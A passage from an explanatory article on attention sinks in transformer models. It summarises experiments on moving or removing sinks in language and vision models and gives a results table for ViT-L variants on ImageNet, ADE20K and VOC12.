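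Fu and colleagues do see an advantage in moving the sink away from a real token. In two-dimensional projections of models with an ordinary sink, the queries cluster around the first token's key, and the other keys lie away from it. In gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next, the queries and keys are more spread out. Fu and colleagues argue that this lets a head distinguish candidates more precisely, but the released models also differ in size, data and training, and the projections don't measure precision.

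A sink can even disappear without any change to the attention function. Rizwan and colleagues trained their small softmax model to predict only the answer to a retrieval question instead of every token. Attention to the first token fell from 31.6 to 4.9 percent, while recall stayed about the same, at 33.3 percent compared with 32.0. This fits the view that sinks form because heads must produce harmless outputs at many positions where they have nothing to contribute. The stable recall is less informative, because naming any value that appeared in the text would score 25 percent.

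In vision models, Fesser and colleagues found that removing one kind of sink can create another. They trained a large vision transformer, ViT-L, with and without a gate. With the gate, near-zero sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, but broadcast sinks, which send a shared vector to all tokens, rose from 0.09 to 3.80.

They then built a separate pathway for this shared information. It pools all the tokens into one summary vector and adds a gate that controls how that vector returns to each token, while a training penalty discourages attention from doing the same. The table gives image classification accuracy on ImageNet and overlap scores on ADE20K and VOC12, two tests that require labelling each region of an image.

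| Variant | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet | ADE20K | VOC12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.09 | 60.2 | 21.2 | 60.1 |
| Gate | 3.80 | 61.0 | 21.6 | 59.5 |
| Separate pathway | 0.04 | 54.9 | 18.1 | 52.7 |
| Both | 0.53 | 60.6 | 21.7 | 61.0 |

The variant with the fewest broadcast sinks had the worst scores on all three tests. Despite many new sinks, the gate alone improved scores on two tests, though it slightly lowered the score on the third. Combining the two gave the best results on both region-labelling tests, with about six times as many broadcast sinks as the standard model.
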